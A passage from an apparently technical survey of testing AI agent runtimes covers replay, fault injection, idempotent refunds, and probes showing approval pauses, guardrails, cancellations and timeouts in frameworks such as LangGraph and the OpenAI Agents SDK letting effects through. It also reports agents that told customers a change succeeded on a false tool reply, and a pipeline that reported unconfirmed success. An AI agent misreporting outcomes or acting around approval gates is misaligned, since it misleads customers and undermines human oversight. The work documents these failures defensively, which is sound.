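A tester can record replies from a real model instead of writing them by hand. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes this feature in cagent, the company's agent runtime. Cagent saves each request to the model along with the reply. During replay, it matches each new request against the saved ones and returns the stored reply without contacting the model. It has to standardise the identifiers of tool calls before matching, because OpenAI generates new random ones each time.

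A recording fixes the model's replies, but the event loop still determines the order of the runtime's tasks, so a hundred replays may all test the same schedule. To search for races, the tester needs to combine the recording with a controlled scheduler.

A recorded session also follows only one path. Suppose the manager approved the refund in the original session but rejects it in the test. The next model request then contains a refusal instead of the payment result, so it may match nothing in the recording. Docker's example for automated testing records the session with every tool call approved automatically, so it contains no rejections. With a scripted provider, the tester can prepare replies for both outcomes.

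### Tools for Python and Node

The tools for Python's asyncio are much less mature than those for Rust or Java. seedloop provides the controlled event loop and simulated clock that the refund test needs, but its developer labels it pre-alpha. It does not control threads, real network connections, files or subprocesses.

Frontrun tests both threads and asynchronous tasks, searching possible execution orders either randomly or systematically. In one example, its systematic search needs to try only two orders to find a lost update, the kind of fault that can break a daily refund limit. Its random search has found 46 concurrency bugs in libraries including SQLAlchemy and urllib3. Schedules for asynchronous code remain valid across Python versions because Frontrun switches tasks only where they await something, but schedules for threads may not because they depend on Python's internal instructions.

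Other tools solve part of the problem. looptime gives asyncio tests a fake clock, although thread pools and network operations can still take real time. bernat.tech's *Deterministic Multithreaded Testing in Python with blanket* (2026) describes a library that lets programmers control the order of worker threads by hand, which helps them reproduce a race they already suspect. *AegisAsync* (2026) analyses a program's compiled code for risky combinations of tasks and events.

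Results from Python may not hold on Node, the JavaScript environment in which many other agents run. Khan found that on Node, unlike in Python, even purely asynchronous tools could have effects after a cancellation. A framework available in both languages therefore needs tests in both.

Worker threads are the most serious gap in asyncio tests, because tools on them can keep running after a stop. A tester can replace the thread pool with simulated jobs on the controlled event loop. Like real threads, these jobs must keep running when the runtime cancels the task waiting for them. Otherwise, the test will pass even though the deployed refund tool would still issue the refund.

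Native libraries, written in languages such as C, cause a similar problem. Frontrun's systematic search cannot track changes inside them. Its random search can still detect a wrong final result, but it can't identify which access caused it. Frontrun can also intercept the libraries' network calls, but it can identify only the server they contact. It therefore treats two unrelated requests to the same server as conflicting, which adds many unnecessary execution orders to the search.

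A more expensive solution is to simulate the computer itself. According to the podcast SE Radio, the company Antithesis built a deterministic virtual machine monitor that runs whole software stacks with simulated hardware, networking and time. This approach controls threads and native libraries without special support in the agent framework.

Outside services still need substitutes, and a payment stub behaves only as its author expects the real service to. TigerBeetle's developers partly address this with a second set of tests. *A Descent Into the Vörtex* (2025) describes how these tests run the released database with real client libraries and disturb the network traffic between them. An agent developer can do the same with a payment provider's test environment, but can't control the order of events inside the provider's servers.

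## Fault injection: crashes, lost replies and retries

A payment service can pay a refund just before the connection breaks or the agent runtime crashes, leaving the runtime with no record that the refund was paid. If the runtime retries, the customer may be refunded twice, and if it assumes that the payment went through, the customer may receive nothing. *Fault injection* tests how software handles these failures by deliberately causing crashes, delays, lost replies or errors at chosen points.

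Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes the gap between performing an effect and recording it as impossible to close. Recording a payment before making it doesn't help, because the runtime may crash between the two steps. The gap does close if the effect and its record are in the same database, where one transaction can save both or neither, but an outside payment service is not part of the runtime's database.

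### A crash at each point of one refund

The usual precaution is *write-ahead logging*, in which a program saves what it is about to do before doing it. Suppose the runtime keeps a ledger on disk and handles each refund as follows:

1. It reserves the refund by saving an entry with the amount and an idempotency key.
2. It marks the entry as in flight and then sends the request.
3. The payment service pays and replies.
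4. The runtime saves the result and marks the entry as complete.

| When the runtime crashes | Ledger entry after the restart | Customer has the money | What the runtime can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reservation | None | No | It sent nothing, but it may also have lost the request |
| After the reservation | Reserved | No | It sent nothing and can continue |
| In flight, before the payment | In flight | Not yet | The payment may or may not have happened |
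| After the payment, before the record | In flight | Yes | The payment may or may not have happened |
| After the record | Complete | Yes | It can return the saved result |

The ledger is the same whether the runtime crashes just before the payment or just after it, so it doesn't show whether the payment was made. The same problem arises if the runtime never crashes but the reply is lost. The "reserved" entry is informative only because the runtime marks it as in flight before sending anything.

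To settle an uncertain entry, the runtime must query the payment service for the outcome, a step called *reconciliation*. The answer "no such payment" can be out of date, because the original request may still be on its way. If the runtime then sends a new request under a new key and the first one arrives later, the service pays twice. Using the same key for both requests lets the service detect the second as a repeat.

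Jarmak lists several conditions for such keys to work. The key must identify the intended effect. If each attempt gets a new key, the service treats a retry as new work, and if the key identifies only the customer, the service merges two legitimate refunds. The service must also claim the key atomically, or two simultaneous requests can both find it unused. It must keep the key for as long as a retry might arrive.

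If the runtime can't determine an action's outcome, it should stop and ask a person. In a demonstration by Jarmak, a simple pipeline crashed after requesting a code merge, requested it again after the restart and reported success. A guarded version requested the merge once, alerted a person and marked the run as failed. The guarded run was more reliable because it didn't report a success it couldn't confirm.

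### Ten kinds of fault in one runtime

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested how much each of these precautions contributes. The trials used 96 responses captured from language models on 24 constructed cases, so no model ran during the trials. The actions were adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, and changing a case's state. The service that performed them recorded their effects separately from the runtime's ledger, so a mistaken ledger entry could not distort the results.

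Xu injected ten classes of fault:

- *Around the effect*: a crash after the reservation, a crash in flight before the effect, a lost or delayed reply, and a crash after the effect but before the record.
- *In storage*: a failure to save evidence of the action, a failure to complete the ledger entry, and tampering with the evidence.
- *In control*: invalid authorisation, a pause or stop, and repeated delivery of the same request.

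The study ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, including 4,000 without faults on each system. It compared four configurations. The fail-open version ran actions even without valid authorisation. The fail-closed version rejected such actions, and a third version also saved authorisations and a log to disk. The full version added the ledger, idempotency keys that the target checked, reconciliation, and sealed evidence that reveals tampering. Xu also tested three ablations, each a copy of the full version with one part or group of parts removed.

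| Outcome | Full version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised effects | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 in the fail-open version |
| Repeated effects after a crash or repeated delivery | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each of the three simpler versions |
| Effects with no final ledger entry | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger steps |
| Successful recoveries | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger steps |
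| Unresolved outcomes after a crash following the effect | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |
| Detected tampering | 89 of 89 | 0 of 89 without sealing |

These counts were the same on both platforms. The simplest fail-closed version also blocked all 100 unauthorised effects, with throughput no lower than the fail-open version's. An authorisation check that runs before the action therefore doesn't need the other mechanisms.

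The figure of 117 in 200 depends on the mix of actions in the test, so it isn't a rate to expect in practice. In a later experiment with lost and delayed replies, the simpler versions repeated every alert and ticket update but never repeated a case transition. The target allowed a transition only from the expected state, which the first request had already changed. Overall, 66 of 100 trials had repeated effects, a figure that also depends on the mix of actions.

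The zeros are also weaker evidence than they would be from 200 independent trials, because the trials reuse the same 24 cases and running them on a second operating system doesn't add new ones. If the trials were independent, the rule of three would limit the probability of a repeated effect to 1.5%.

### Preventing duplicates is not recovery

Without reconciliation, Xu's runtime repeated no effects, but it left the outcome unresolved after all 100 crashes that followed an effect. Although the target had performed each action once, the runtime found an unfinished ledger entry and correctly neither repeated the action nor assumed it had succeeded.

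In the refund example, the customer has received the right amount, but the agent can't confirm the refund or continue with work that depends on it. An employee who sees the unresolved entry might also issue the refund by hand. The payment service would treat that as a new payment because the employee's request would not include the original key.

The ablation without the ledger steps caused no repeated effects in 300 trials, because the target still checked the keys. Preventing repeated effects therefore didn't require the runtime's own records, although establishing what had happened did. Xu removed four related functions at once in this ablation, so the study can't show which of them recovery needs.

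Some payment services store their reply and return it whenever they receive the same key again, so a retry reveals the outcome of the first payment without making a second. A service that only rejects the repeated key also prevents a second payment, but the runtime may still lack the transaction number or even confirmation that the first payment succeeded.

Recovery reduces throughput. The full version completed roughly one-seventh as many operations per second as the fail-open version (42 versus 319 on Linux, 3.0 versus 20.6 on Windows). The study didn't measure how much each part contributed to the slowdown, and the Windows machine saved its output to an external USB drive, so the ratio may not apply to other systems.

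The full version also did not complete an action unless its evidence had been saved. When Xu made saving the evidence fail, 75 of 100 trials remained unresolved. The runtime saved the evidence only after sending the action to the target, so this check protected the audit record but couldn't prevent the action's effect.

### Killing the process at the right point

Jarmak names five points at which the test stops the process: before sending the request, after sending it but before the effect, after the effect but before the reply, after the reply but before the record, and after the record. A test that kills the runtime "about two seconds into the step" interrupts whichever operation happens to be running. A tool with several effects needs a separate series of tests for each effect.

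The test must confirm that it killed the process at the intended point. If the process finished normally, the trial is invalid and does not count as a successful recovery. Tests that drop or delay replies also need to confirm each fault. In Xu's first trials of this kind, the test program kept no direct evidence of whether it had dropped or delayed each reply, so Xu classified 500 observations on each platform as unknown and ran a new experiment that recorded every injected fault.

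Jarmak adds two safeguards against a test that passes for the wrong reason. The test program must not give the restarted runtime any information it would lack in production. The tester should also run a naive version that restarts from the first step. If this version causes no duplicates when the crash comes after the effect, the test is faulty.

One successful restart is not enough either. Jarmak cites a study of data-processing systems by Vogel and colleagues in which the impact of a failure changed as failures accumulated. Jarmak's own evidence is much more limited. It consists of one kill in one configuration, which passed all 13 checks. A planned comparison of workflow engines never took place.

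The code that handles failures can fail too. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) defines 12 injection points, four of which raise errors inside the rollback itself. One of these errors is a cancellation, a good choice because Python code that catches ordinary errors doesn't catch it. The planned experiment tests each point 50 times under each of two designs, for 1,200 trials.

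### Several effects that belong together

A ledger entry for each call doesn't help when one effect makes sense only if another succeeds. Suppose an agent has to reserve a hotel and a flight and e-mail the customer a confirmation. If the flight reservation fails after the e-mail is sent, the agent can cancel the hotel but can't withdraw the e-mail.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) groups such calls into a transaction. Its runtime performs reversible effects immediately and stores instructions for undoing them. It queues irreversible effects, such as the e-mail, and notifies the agent that they are waiting. Once the agent's calls have finished, the runtime *seals* the transaction so that nobody can add to it. It then waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive and checks that nothing the agent read has changed. If the check passes, it sends the e-mail.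 Otherwise it discards the e-mail and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault on each tool call. Atomix completed 57% of 30 tasks with no duplicates or leftover effects. Six alternatives completed 0% to 7%. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work succeeded on 53%, which is statistically indistinguishable from Atomix's result. Without faults, Atomix completed six of ten tasks, so most of its failures in the test with faults probably came from the agent's mistakes.

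Two further experiments tested lost replies and duplicate delivery separately, each at a fault rate of 10%. When the only faults were errors after the effect had taken place, Atomix completed 63% of tasks, checkpoint replay 57%, and the other methods 20% to 43%. When the only faults were duplicate deliveries, all methods completed between 53% and 73%, and the version without transactions scored highest. The samples are small, but the results support Xu's distinction, since not knowing the outcome did more damage on these tasks than receiving a request twice.

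In another test, Mohammadi and colleagues aborted 500 transactions whose e-mails should not go out. Atomix sent none, while checkpoint replay sent 200 and a method that only undoes effects afterwards sent 400. Two other methods also sent none after the researchers wrote special handling for e-mail. Atomix's result depends on correct labels, because it sent 300 e-mails when the researchers gave them the wrong class. The count also leaves out cases in which the mail service acts before the runtime records the call, so it doesn't show that Atomix handles them.

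Even a sealed transaction can't guarantee that two irreversible effects either both happen or both don't. If the runtime sends an e-mail and the bank transfer then fails, the runtime can only report which one happened. Preventing this would require both outside services to support a joint commit.

### When the reply is false

A tool can also return a false reply. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a tool that reported "success" but left an airline reservation unchanged. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false reply, for instance by telling the customer that it had changed the flight.

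The agent had contrary evidence before it relied on the false reply in only 17 of the 101 runs. In 57 runs it never saw any, and in the other 27 it looked up the unchanged reservation only after relying on the reply.

He and colleagues therefore require more than a successful injection as evidence for such a claim. The contrary evidence must come from an authoritative source, concern the same reservation and the same attempted change, and, combined with what the agent already knows, be enough to contradict the reply. It must also appear before the agent first uses the affected fact. The researchers admitted a test case only if they could show that an agent could obtain this evidence in time through its normal tools, and then checked separately whether the agent had done so in each run.

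The second check matters because the same fault tested different things in different models. One model reread the reservation before using the result in all 29 of its runs, and another reread it in none of its 30. When the researchers removed a cue that encouraged rereading, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none. A runtime that leaves reconciliation to the model therefore depends on whether that model tends to reread and on small details of the interface. Ordinary code can instead reread the reservation after every change.

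### Faults in the safety layer

The check can also time out or crash, or its verdict can get lost. Suppose a company processes 10,000 refunds a day and its policy service times out on 1% of them. If the check fails open, 100 refunds a day go out unchecked, and anyone who can slow the policy service down can increase that number. If it fails closed, those 100 refunds are delayed instead.

A verdict may still arrive after the timeout. Khan tested this by setting SoundGate's watchdog to reject held effects after half a second. After the rejection, the gate refused both a resubmission of the effect and a late but genuine approval.

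A lost verdict is harder to handle. SoundGate adds each release to a write-ahead log and forces the entry onto the disk before replying to the tool. If the gate crashes between these steps, the log contains a release that the tool never received. The tool then resubmits the refund, and the gate refuses it as a duplicate. Khan argues correctly that this can't cause a second release, but in this case the refund was never paid.

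The runtime receives the same refusal if the tool paid and then crashed. SoundGate's wrapper returns a refusal to the agent as an ordinary result meaning that the effect did not take place. That is true of the latest attempt, but the earlier one may have paid. A runtime that receives a duplicate refusal therefore has to query the payment service to find out whether the payment went through, just as it would for an entry marked in flight.

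When SoundGate restarts, it replays the log before accepting requests. If the last entry is incomplete, the gate skips it, because it can't yet have acknowledged it. If an earlier entry is damaged, the gate does not start, because the lost data could include a release or a cancellation. The log does not include held effects, so a refund waiting for a manager is lost in the restart and the runtime has to submit it again.

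Khan tested whether the tool would act while the gate was down. The tool did not perform its effect when the gate had never been started, or on the next submission after Khan killed the gate during a session. After a restart, the gate released new work and still blocked a repeat of an effect from before the crash.

Failing closed doesn't help when the check runs but wrongly approves a request. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten kinds of fault into five agent applications. In one kind, a guardrail recorded "pass" for a request it should have blocked. The best language model identified the right kind of fault from the recorded telemetry in only 24.8% of cases. The bypassed guardrail remained nearly impossible to diagnose, even with a fault-free recording for comparison.

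A more direct test is to break the check deliberately and see whether its own test suite detects the fault. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) does this for three ways of connecting an agent to a policy service. It injects ten kinds of fault into every call, one kind per run, for a total of 30 runs with faults and one without. An undetected fault does not count as a miss in cases where it can't change anything observable.

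### What failing closed costs

When a gate that fails closed is down, none of the actions it governs can run. A gate that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Most refunds can wait that long, but the same gate might also block an agent from freezing a stolen card, so refusing isn't always the safe choice.

Restarting can be quick. SoundGate replayed a log of 1.7 million entries in 1.7 seconds, or 3.3 seconds when the log was not already in memory. Restarting takes longer if the log is damaged, because the gate stays closed until an operator repairs the log.

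Saving verdicts to disk also slows each request. With a single client, the median admission time rose from 51 microseconds in memory to 9.7 milliseconds with the log. The increase is nearly 200-fold, but it adds only about 5% to a payment that takes 200 milliseconds, and much less to one that waits for a manager.

Running several copies of the gate shortens outages. In an experiment with three copies, Khan killed the one in charge, and another took over within 1.9 seconds. The new one refused to repeat an effect that the first had already released. Each verdict has to reach a second copy before the gate replies, and with a simulated network delay of 10 milliseconds per round trip, the median admission took 21.5 milliseconds. Khan tested this takeover only once, and the proofs about SoundGate don't cover the software that coordinates the copies.

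### Beyond one machine and a cooperative target

After a process is killed, the operating system still holds the data the process wrote and can save it to disk later, but a power failure can destroy that data. A gate that does not force its log onto the disk could therefore pass Khan's kill tests and still lose releases in a power failure. Xu likewise warns that the study's process kills are not equivalent to a power failure.

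Tests on one machine also leave out workers that seem to have crashed but are still running. Suppose worker A sends a request for a $20 refund but loses its connection, and the runtime hands the job to worker B. A manager then changes the amount to $15, so B sends a new request with a new idempotency key. If A's delayed request also arrives, the customer receives $35, because the different keys don't mark the second request as a duplicate.

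Jarmak describes a remedy from Google's lock service, Chubby. Each new owner of a job receives a higher number than the previous owner, and the receiving service rejects requests that carry an older number. Here the payment service would reject A's request once B had taken over, but only if it checks the numbers.

Xu's target similarly made recovery easier. It checked idempotency keys, recorded what it had done and answered queries about that record, all in a database on the same machine. The 300 successful recoveries show that the runtime can use such answers, but not how often a commercial service would provide them. Some remote services don't support idempotency keys at all.

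## Tests of the stop controls in shipped agent frameworks

In March 2025, the GitHub user rach (2025) reported in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* that version 0.0.7 of the OpenAI Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, started the input guardrail and the agent's first step together. The guardrail could therefore refuse a request too late to stop the agent from acting on it. For example, the agent might delete a file before a guardrail meant to prevent deletions had finished its check. Another developer saw this kind of failure in version 0.1.0, where traces showed tools running after the guardrail had correctly raised its exception.

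rach proposed making the first step wait. A maintainer closed the proposal, replying that the behaviour was intended and documented, and that developers who wanted the check to come first could await it in their own code before starting the agent. When rach asked why the agent started early, the maintainer cited latency. If the guardrail approves the request, the agent has already made progress.

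Suppose the model takes 2 seconds to request a refund. The guardrail usually takes 0.8 seconds but occasionally needs 3.

| Design | Guardrail approves after 0.8 s | Guardrail refuses after 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail and agent run in parallel | Refund starts after 2 s | Refund starts after 2 s, before the refusal |
| Agent waits for the guardrail | Refund starts after 2.8 s | Refund never starts |
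| Model runs in parallel, but tools wait for the guardrail | Refund starts after 2 s | Refund never starts |

If only the tools wait for the guardrail, the agent is as fast as with full parallelism whenever the guardrail finishes before the model. A model's tool request has no outside effect until the runtime carries it out, so reducing latency is a good reason to start the model early but a much weaker reason to run its tools early. The remaining drawback is some wasted computation when the guardrail blocks the run.

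In October 2025, the SDK gained a blocking mode, which developers select by turning off `run_in_parallel`. Parallel execution is still the default. RVV-karma's accompanying documentation recommended blocking mode to save costs and prevent race conditions. Reviewers caught a flaw in how the change handled streaming, where the application receives output while the agent is still working. Tests of the blocking mode should therefore cover streamed runs as well as ordinary ones.

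The main guardrail example in OpenAI's current guide turns parallel mode off. But even a blocking input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain. If a support agent hands the customer to a refund agent, the guardrail does not run again, so OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that performs the action. According to OpenAI's documentation for the JavaScript version, a tool input guardrail runs before every call to its tool and can reject the call.

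### Six frameworks, tested without a model

Khan tested whether the stop controls in six open-source frameworks satisfy the barrier contract. LangGraph runs a graph of functions, called nodes, in successive rounds, and LangGraph.js is its JavaScript version. LlamaIndex Workflows passes events between steps, and Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen, passes messages. The OpenAI Agents SDK can run several tool calls from one model turn in parallel. CrewAI assigns tasks to agents with different roles.

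Each test, or probe, is the smallest workflow that could show one kind of violation. Its tools write to a log at the commit point instead of sending an e-mail or moving money, so the log records when and how often each effect happens. Before running the probes, Khan fixed criteria that match the contract's clauses. An *approval leak* breaks the pause clause because another effect in the same step executes while the run is waiting for a decision. Repeating an earlier effect on resume breaks the resume clause, and an effect that happens after a reported cancellation or timeout breaks the stop clause.

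The probes used no model. In the OpenAI SDK, where a step is a model turn, a script supplied a turn containing the necessary tool calls. The probes therefore show how a framework handles a given plan. Measuring how often live models produce such plans would require separate tests.

| Framework and version | Approval leak | Double execution on resume | Effect after cancellation, tool on a worker thread | Effect after cancellation, asynchronous tool | Effect after timeout |
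|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes | – | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Not comparable | – | Yes | – | No, but the timeout arrives late |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |

A dash means that the test does not apply or that Khan did not run it. Every verdict was the same in at least three environments, and LangGraph also behaved identically in two adjacent releases.

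CrewAI's human input feature asks for feedback after a tool has run. Since there is no pause before the action that another effect could leak through, Khan leaves CrewAI out of the approval count. The other five implementations all leaked. They represent four independent designs, because LangGraph.js is a port of LangGraph.

Khan considers the approval leak the most serious violation because it makes a rejection useless for an irreversible action. In the leaking runs, the other effect happened before the framework returned control to a program that could deliver a decision, so even an immediate rejection would have come too late.

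To check this, Khan repeated the LangGraph test with pauses of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds. The effect leaked in all 20 runs at every length. Khan also had the tool send a real web request to a local server instead of writing to a log. The request arrived 512 milliseconds before the rejection, which was the delay Khan had scripted.

### Where LangGraph's approval leak comes from

Khan generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph because a hand-written probe might use an unusual workflow that happens to leak. Each workflow was a branching tree of three to eight nodes. One randomly chosen node requested approval, one to three others had effects, and the rest only read data. Whether an effect leaked depended entirely on its position relative to the approval request.

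| Position of the effect | Effects that executed during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel branch, same round as the approval request | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel branch, later round | 0 of 331 |
| Downstream of the approval request | 0 of 363 |

LangGraph starts all the nodes that are ready in a round together. An approval request suspends its own node and prevents the next round from starting, but the other nodes in the current round finish their work. This leak follows predictably from the scheduling rule, so repeating one of these workflows many times, as a tester might when looking for a race condition, would produce the same result each time.

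A developer can avoid the leak in LangGraph by moving an effect to a later round, but a later edit outside the approval code can undo this protection. Suppose a refund asks for a manager's approval in round 3, while a parallel branch looks up an address in round 3 and sends an e-mail in round 4. The e-mail waits for the manager. If someone removes the lookup because the address is already available, the e-mail moves to round 3 and goes out during the pause.

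All the workflows were trees, so the experiment did not cover nodes that wait for several branches to join. It also explains the leak only in LangGraph. The probes show that the other frameworks leak too, but not whether the cause is the same.

Another way to avoid the leak is to collect every approval before any tool starts. LangChain, which develops LangGraph, offers a ready-made approval component for agents. It acts after the model replies and before the tools run. According to a note accompanying LangChain's code, the component makes one combined request for all the calls that need approval. In the source code, as listed by Supermodel Tools, the calls that need no approval stay in the same batch while the component processes the decisions.

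An e-mail that needs no approval should therefore wait along with the refund. However, LangChain's reference says that approved-by-default tools "execute immediately without interruption", which could mean that the e-mail is sent without waiting. Khan's probes tested LangGraph's basic `interrupt` function, so they don't show which reading is correct. Even if the component holds the whole batch, it can control only the calls in one agent's turn, not effects in other branches of a larger graph.

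### Resuming, cancelling and timing out

When a run resumes after a request for approval, LangGraph restarts the node that made the request from its first line, so it repeats any effect that came before the request. If the node charges a card and then asks a manager whether to ship the order, approving the shipment charges the card again. The frameworks that don't repeat effects keep completed work. Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI SDK save earlier results in the state from which the run resumes, and LlamaIndex restores the progress of its steps. Microsoft's framework also passed the test when a new process restored the run from disk.

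This difference depends partly on how the developer divides the workflow. In the 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, the approval node ran again every time, but each effect in a completed node ran exactly once. Putting the card charge in an earlier node would therefore prevent the second charge when the run resumes. Developers using LlamaIndex still have to make some effects safe to repeat. According to LlamaIndex's *durable workflows*, completed steps do not run again, but a step that is still running when the program saves its state starts again from the top.

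In the cancellation tests, as described earlier, tools on Python worker threads and asynchronous tools on Node keep running after a stop. Even LlamaIndex's own cancellation function raises an error only inside the workflow and does not reach the thread. A developer who moves a tool from Python to Node, or from asynchronous code to a thread, can therefore lose a working stop control without changing what the tool does.

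Cancelling a LangGraph run partway through a node can also cause an action to be repeated later. A member of LangChain's forum, replying to CxyZyr's *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, explained that LangGraph saves its state only between rounds, so a cancelled run resumes from the last saved state and repeats the unfinished node. If that node had already issued a refund, repeating it could refund the customer twice. The forum member knew of no official way to force a running graph to stop.

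The frameworks differed most on timeouts:

- LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no timeout for a whole run in the tested versions, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. Both allowed effects after it.
- LangGraph.js also allowed an effect after the timeout.
- LlamaIndex passed the test.
- The OpenAI SDK stopped asynchronous tools correctly and refused to attach its own timeout to a synchronous tool.
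- CrewAI reported the timeout only after the work had finished and the effect had landed.

CrewAI technically passes Khan's criterion because nothing happens after the caller receives the timeout. But an operator who sets a 30-second limit on a two-minute operation will wait the full two minutes, and the operation will still take effect. The OpenAI SDK's refusal is more useful because the developer learns while building the agent that the timeout can't work for that tool.

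### What durable execution adds

One possible remedy is to run the agent on a durable-execution engine such as Temporal. In Khan's tests, Temporal prevented repeated effects but let a parallel branch act during an approval pause. Khan used server version 1.31.2 and Python SDK version 1.30.0, and switched off automatic retries so they could not cause duplicates.

In the test for double execution, an operation performed its effect and the workflow then waited for approval. Khan shut down the worker program, delivered the decision and started a new worker, which had to replay the workflow's entire history. Temporal supplied the recorded result instead of running the operation again, so the effect happened once. Because the result was recorded before the worker stopped, this test doesn't cover a crash between an effect and its recording.

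Temporal uses the same records to rebuild a workflow from what has already happened. They don't delay an operation that is ready to run, so an approval barrier needs a separate rule that makes the operation wait.

Whether cancellation stopped an operation depended on how the developer wrote it. Temporal delivers cancellations through *heartbeats*, which are regular signals from a running operation. An operation on a worker thread that sent no heartbeats still took effect after the caller had received the cancellation. When the same operation sent heartbeats, it detected the cancellation and had no effect. An operation that ran past its deadline also took effect after the caller had received the timeout.

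Temporal documents these rules and promises no approval barrier, so Khan treats it as a comparison and doesn't count it among the frameworks that break their implied contract. Moving an agent to Temporal can still be worthwhile for recovery, but it requires rewriting the agent's control flow and won't fix leaking approvals.

### Did the frameworks promise a barrier?

For some of the controls, it is true that the framework never promised a barrier. OpenAI documents that its input guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default. LangChain documents that a LangGraph node restarts from the beginning after an approval, and advises developers to make any effects that come before the approval safe to repeat. An answer in the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* calls this behaviour "the contract".

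The objection is less convincing for approval pauses. LangChain describes LangGraph's interrupts as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", and recommends them before critical actions such as database changes. According to OpenAI's guide, "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". A reader would reasonably take "graph execution" and "the run" to include parallel branches. In the tested frameworks' documentation, Khan found no warning that other effects can go ahead during the pause.

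Strands Agents, which was not among the six frameworks, gives such a warning in one sentence, listed as a rule for tools that pause for human input: "All tools running concurrently will execute." An operator who reads it knows that approving one call does not control whether the others run, and can add a separate gate or run the tools in sequence.

Khan also cites an open issue filed by a LangGraph maintainer as evidence that maintainers intend a pause to be a barrier. In the issue, a node requests two approvals and runs again after receiving only one answer. This suggests that the maintainer wants a node to wait for all its own answers, but not necessarily that a pause in one node should stop another from sending an e-mail. LangGraph's maintainers also classify the issue as an enhancement. The wording of the documentation is better evidence for Khan's argument.

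Whether the leak counts as a bug mainly affects who should fix it. An unwanted refund can go out even when the framework behaves as designed, so the practical test is whether the application's own approval requirement holds.

### Thirteen public incidents

Khan searched public issue trackers for similar failures outside the probes. An initial collection contained 11 direct incidents, five involving parallel approvals and six involving repeated work on resume. A wider search of all six frameworks' trackers produced 130 candidates. After reading the full discussions, Khan added two cancellation failures, bringing the total to 13, all from the trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Another 24 reports from the wider search were related but did not meet the criteria for a direct incident.

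The reports give the strongest evidence on resuming and cancelling, where users described work that ran again or continued after a stop. In one report, a LlamaIndex workflow handler ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. LlamaIndex passed Khan's timeout probe, so passing one test does not cover every workflow.

None of the 13 reports describes an action that ran while a person was still deciding whether to approve it. The five incidents involving parallel approvals concern how the framework matches answers to requests. In *interrupt() calls in parallel tools generate identical IDs, making multi-interrupt resume impossible*, for example, AbhinaavRamesh describes three tools in one LangGraph node that each asked for approval. All three requests received the same identifier, so the program's table of answers had room for only one answer, and two of the tools stayed stuck.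 This failure blocks actions that a person may have approved, rather than letting them run before the person decides.

The evidence for leaks comes from Khan's experiments, not from user reports. Leaks may still happen in practice without being reported, because operators may not notice a leaked effect or may blame the tool for it.

The 13 incidents also can't show how often the controls fail. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many runs used an approval, a resume or a cancellation, and how many of those runs went wrong. Issue trackers record neither number. Most users who encounter a fault may never report it, and several people may report the same fault.

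Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, collected 15,822 issues from five agent frameworks and kept 5,669 as bug reports. Dividing by the number of issues would not help, because a share of those reports would measure what people choose to report, and the five frameworks only partly overlap with Khan's.

Zhu and colleagues found more issues for CrewAI (1,770) than for LangGraph (1,184), yet none of the incidents came from CrewAI. This casts doubt on Khan's explanation that LangGraph is prominent among the incidents partly because it has the largest public tracker. Khan's other explanation, that LangGraph's approval feature is the most widely used, fits better, especially since CrewAI has no approval prompt before an action.

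### What maintainers have changed

OpenAI's blocking mode is the clearest change. It lets developers prevent the guardrail race with one setting, although those who keep the default are still exposed to it. Blocking mode doesn't fix the separate approval leak in the OpenAI SDK, which Khan found in version 0.17.7, long after the mode had arrived. Making an input guardrail finish before the agent starts doesn't control what happens when two later tool calls run together and only one needs approval.

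LangGraph's maintainers merged a partial fix for single approvals and, in January 2026, closed three bugs that affected parallel approval requests. LangChain's current documentation explains how to answer several requests at once by matching each answer to an identifier. The broader issue about nodes with several pending approvals was still open in July 2026.

Khan also reported a fault in how LangGraph saves its progress. LangChain promises that LangGraph, in its most durable mode, writes every checkpoint before the next step starts. Khan found that LangGraph did not enforce an order between saving a completed task's results and saving the next checkpoint. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated the task and its effects, while another did not. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate runs, and three proposed changes would enforce the order. Khan left this report out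 of the 13 incidents because it was not from a third party.

The current LangGraph documentation covers features from version 1.2.12, five patch releases after the version Khan tested. It still describes nodes restarting on resume and still does not mention effects in parallel branches. This suggests that the behaviour has not changed, but only rerunning the probe on the newer version would confirm it. Khan recommends that frameworks include such probes in their test suites, so that an update can't reopen a leak unnoticed.

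## Whether an approval still covers the action when it runs

A gate can wait for a verdict and still release an action that nobody approved, because something relevant may change between the decision and the effect. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* fault. Suppose a manager approves a $20 refund to Alice, and one of these changes happens before the payment:

- *The arguments change.* The agent resubmits the refund for $900, and the runtime pays that amount.
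- *The state of the world changes.* Alice's bank reverses the original charge, so the refund would repay her a second time.
- *The permission changes.* The manager revokes the approval, but the runtime relies on the copy it saved earlier.

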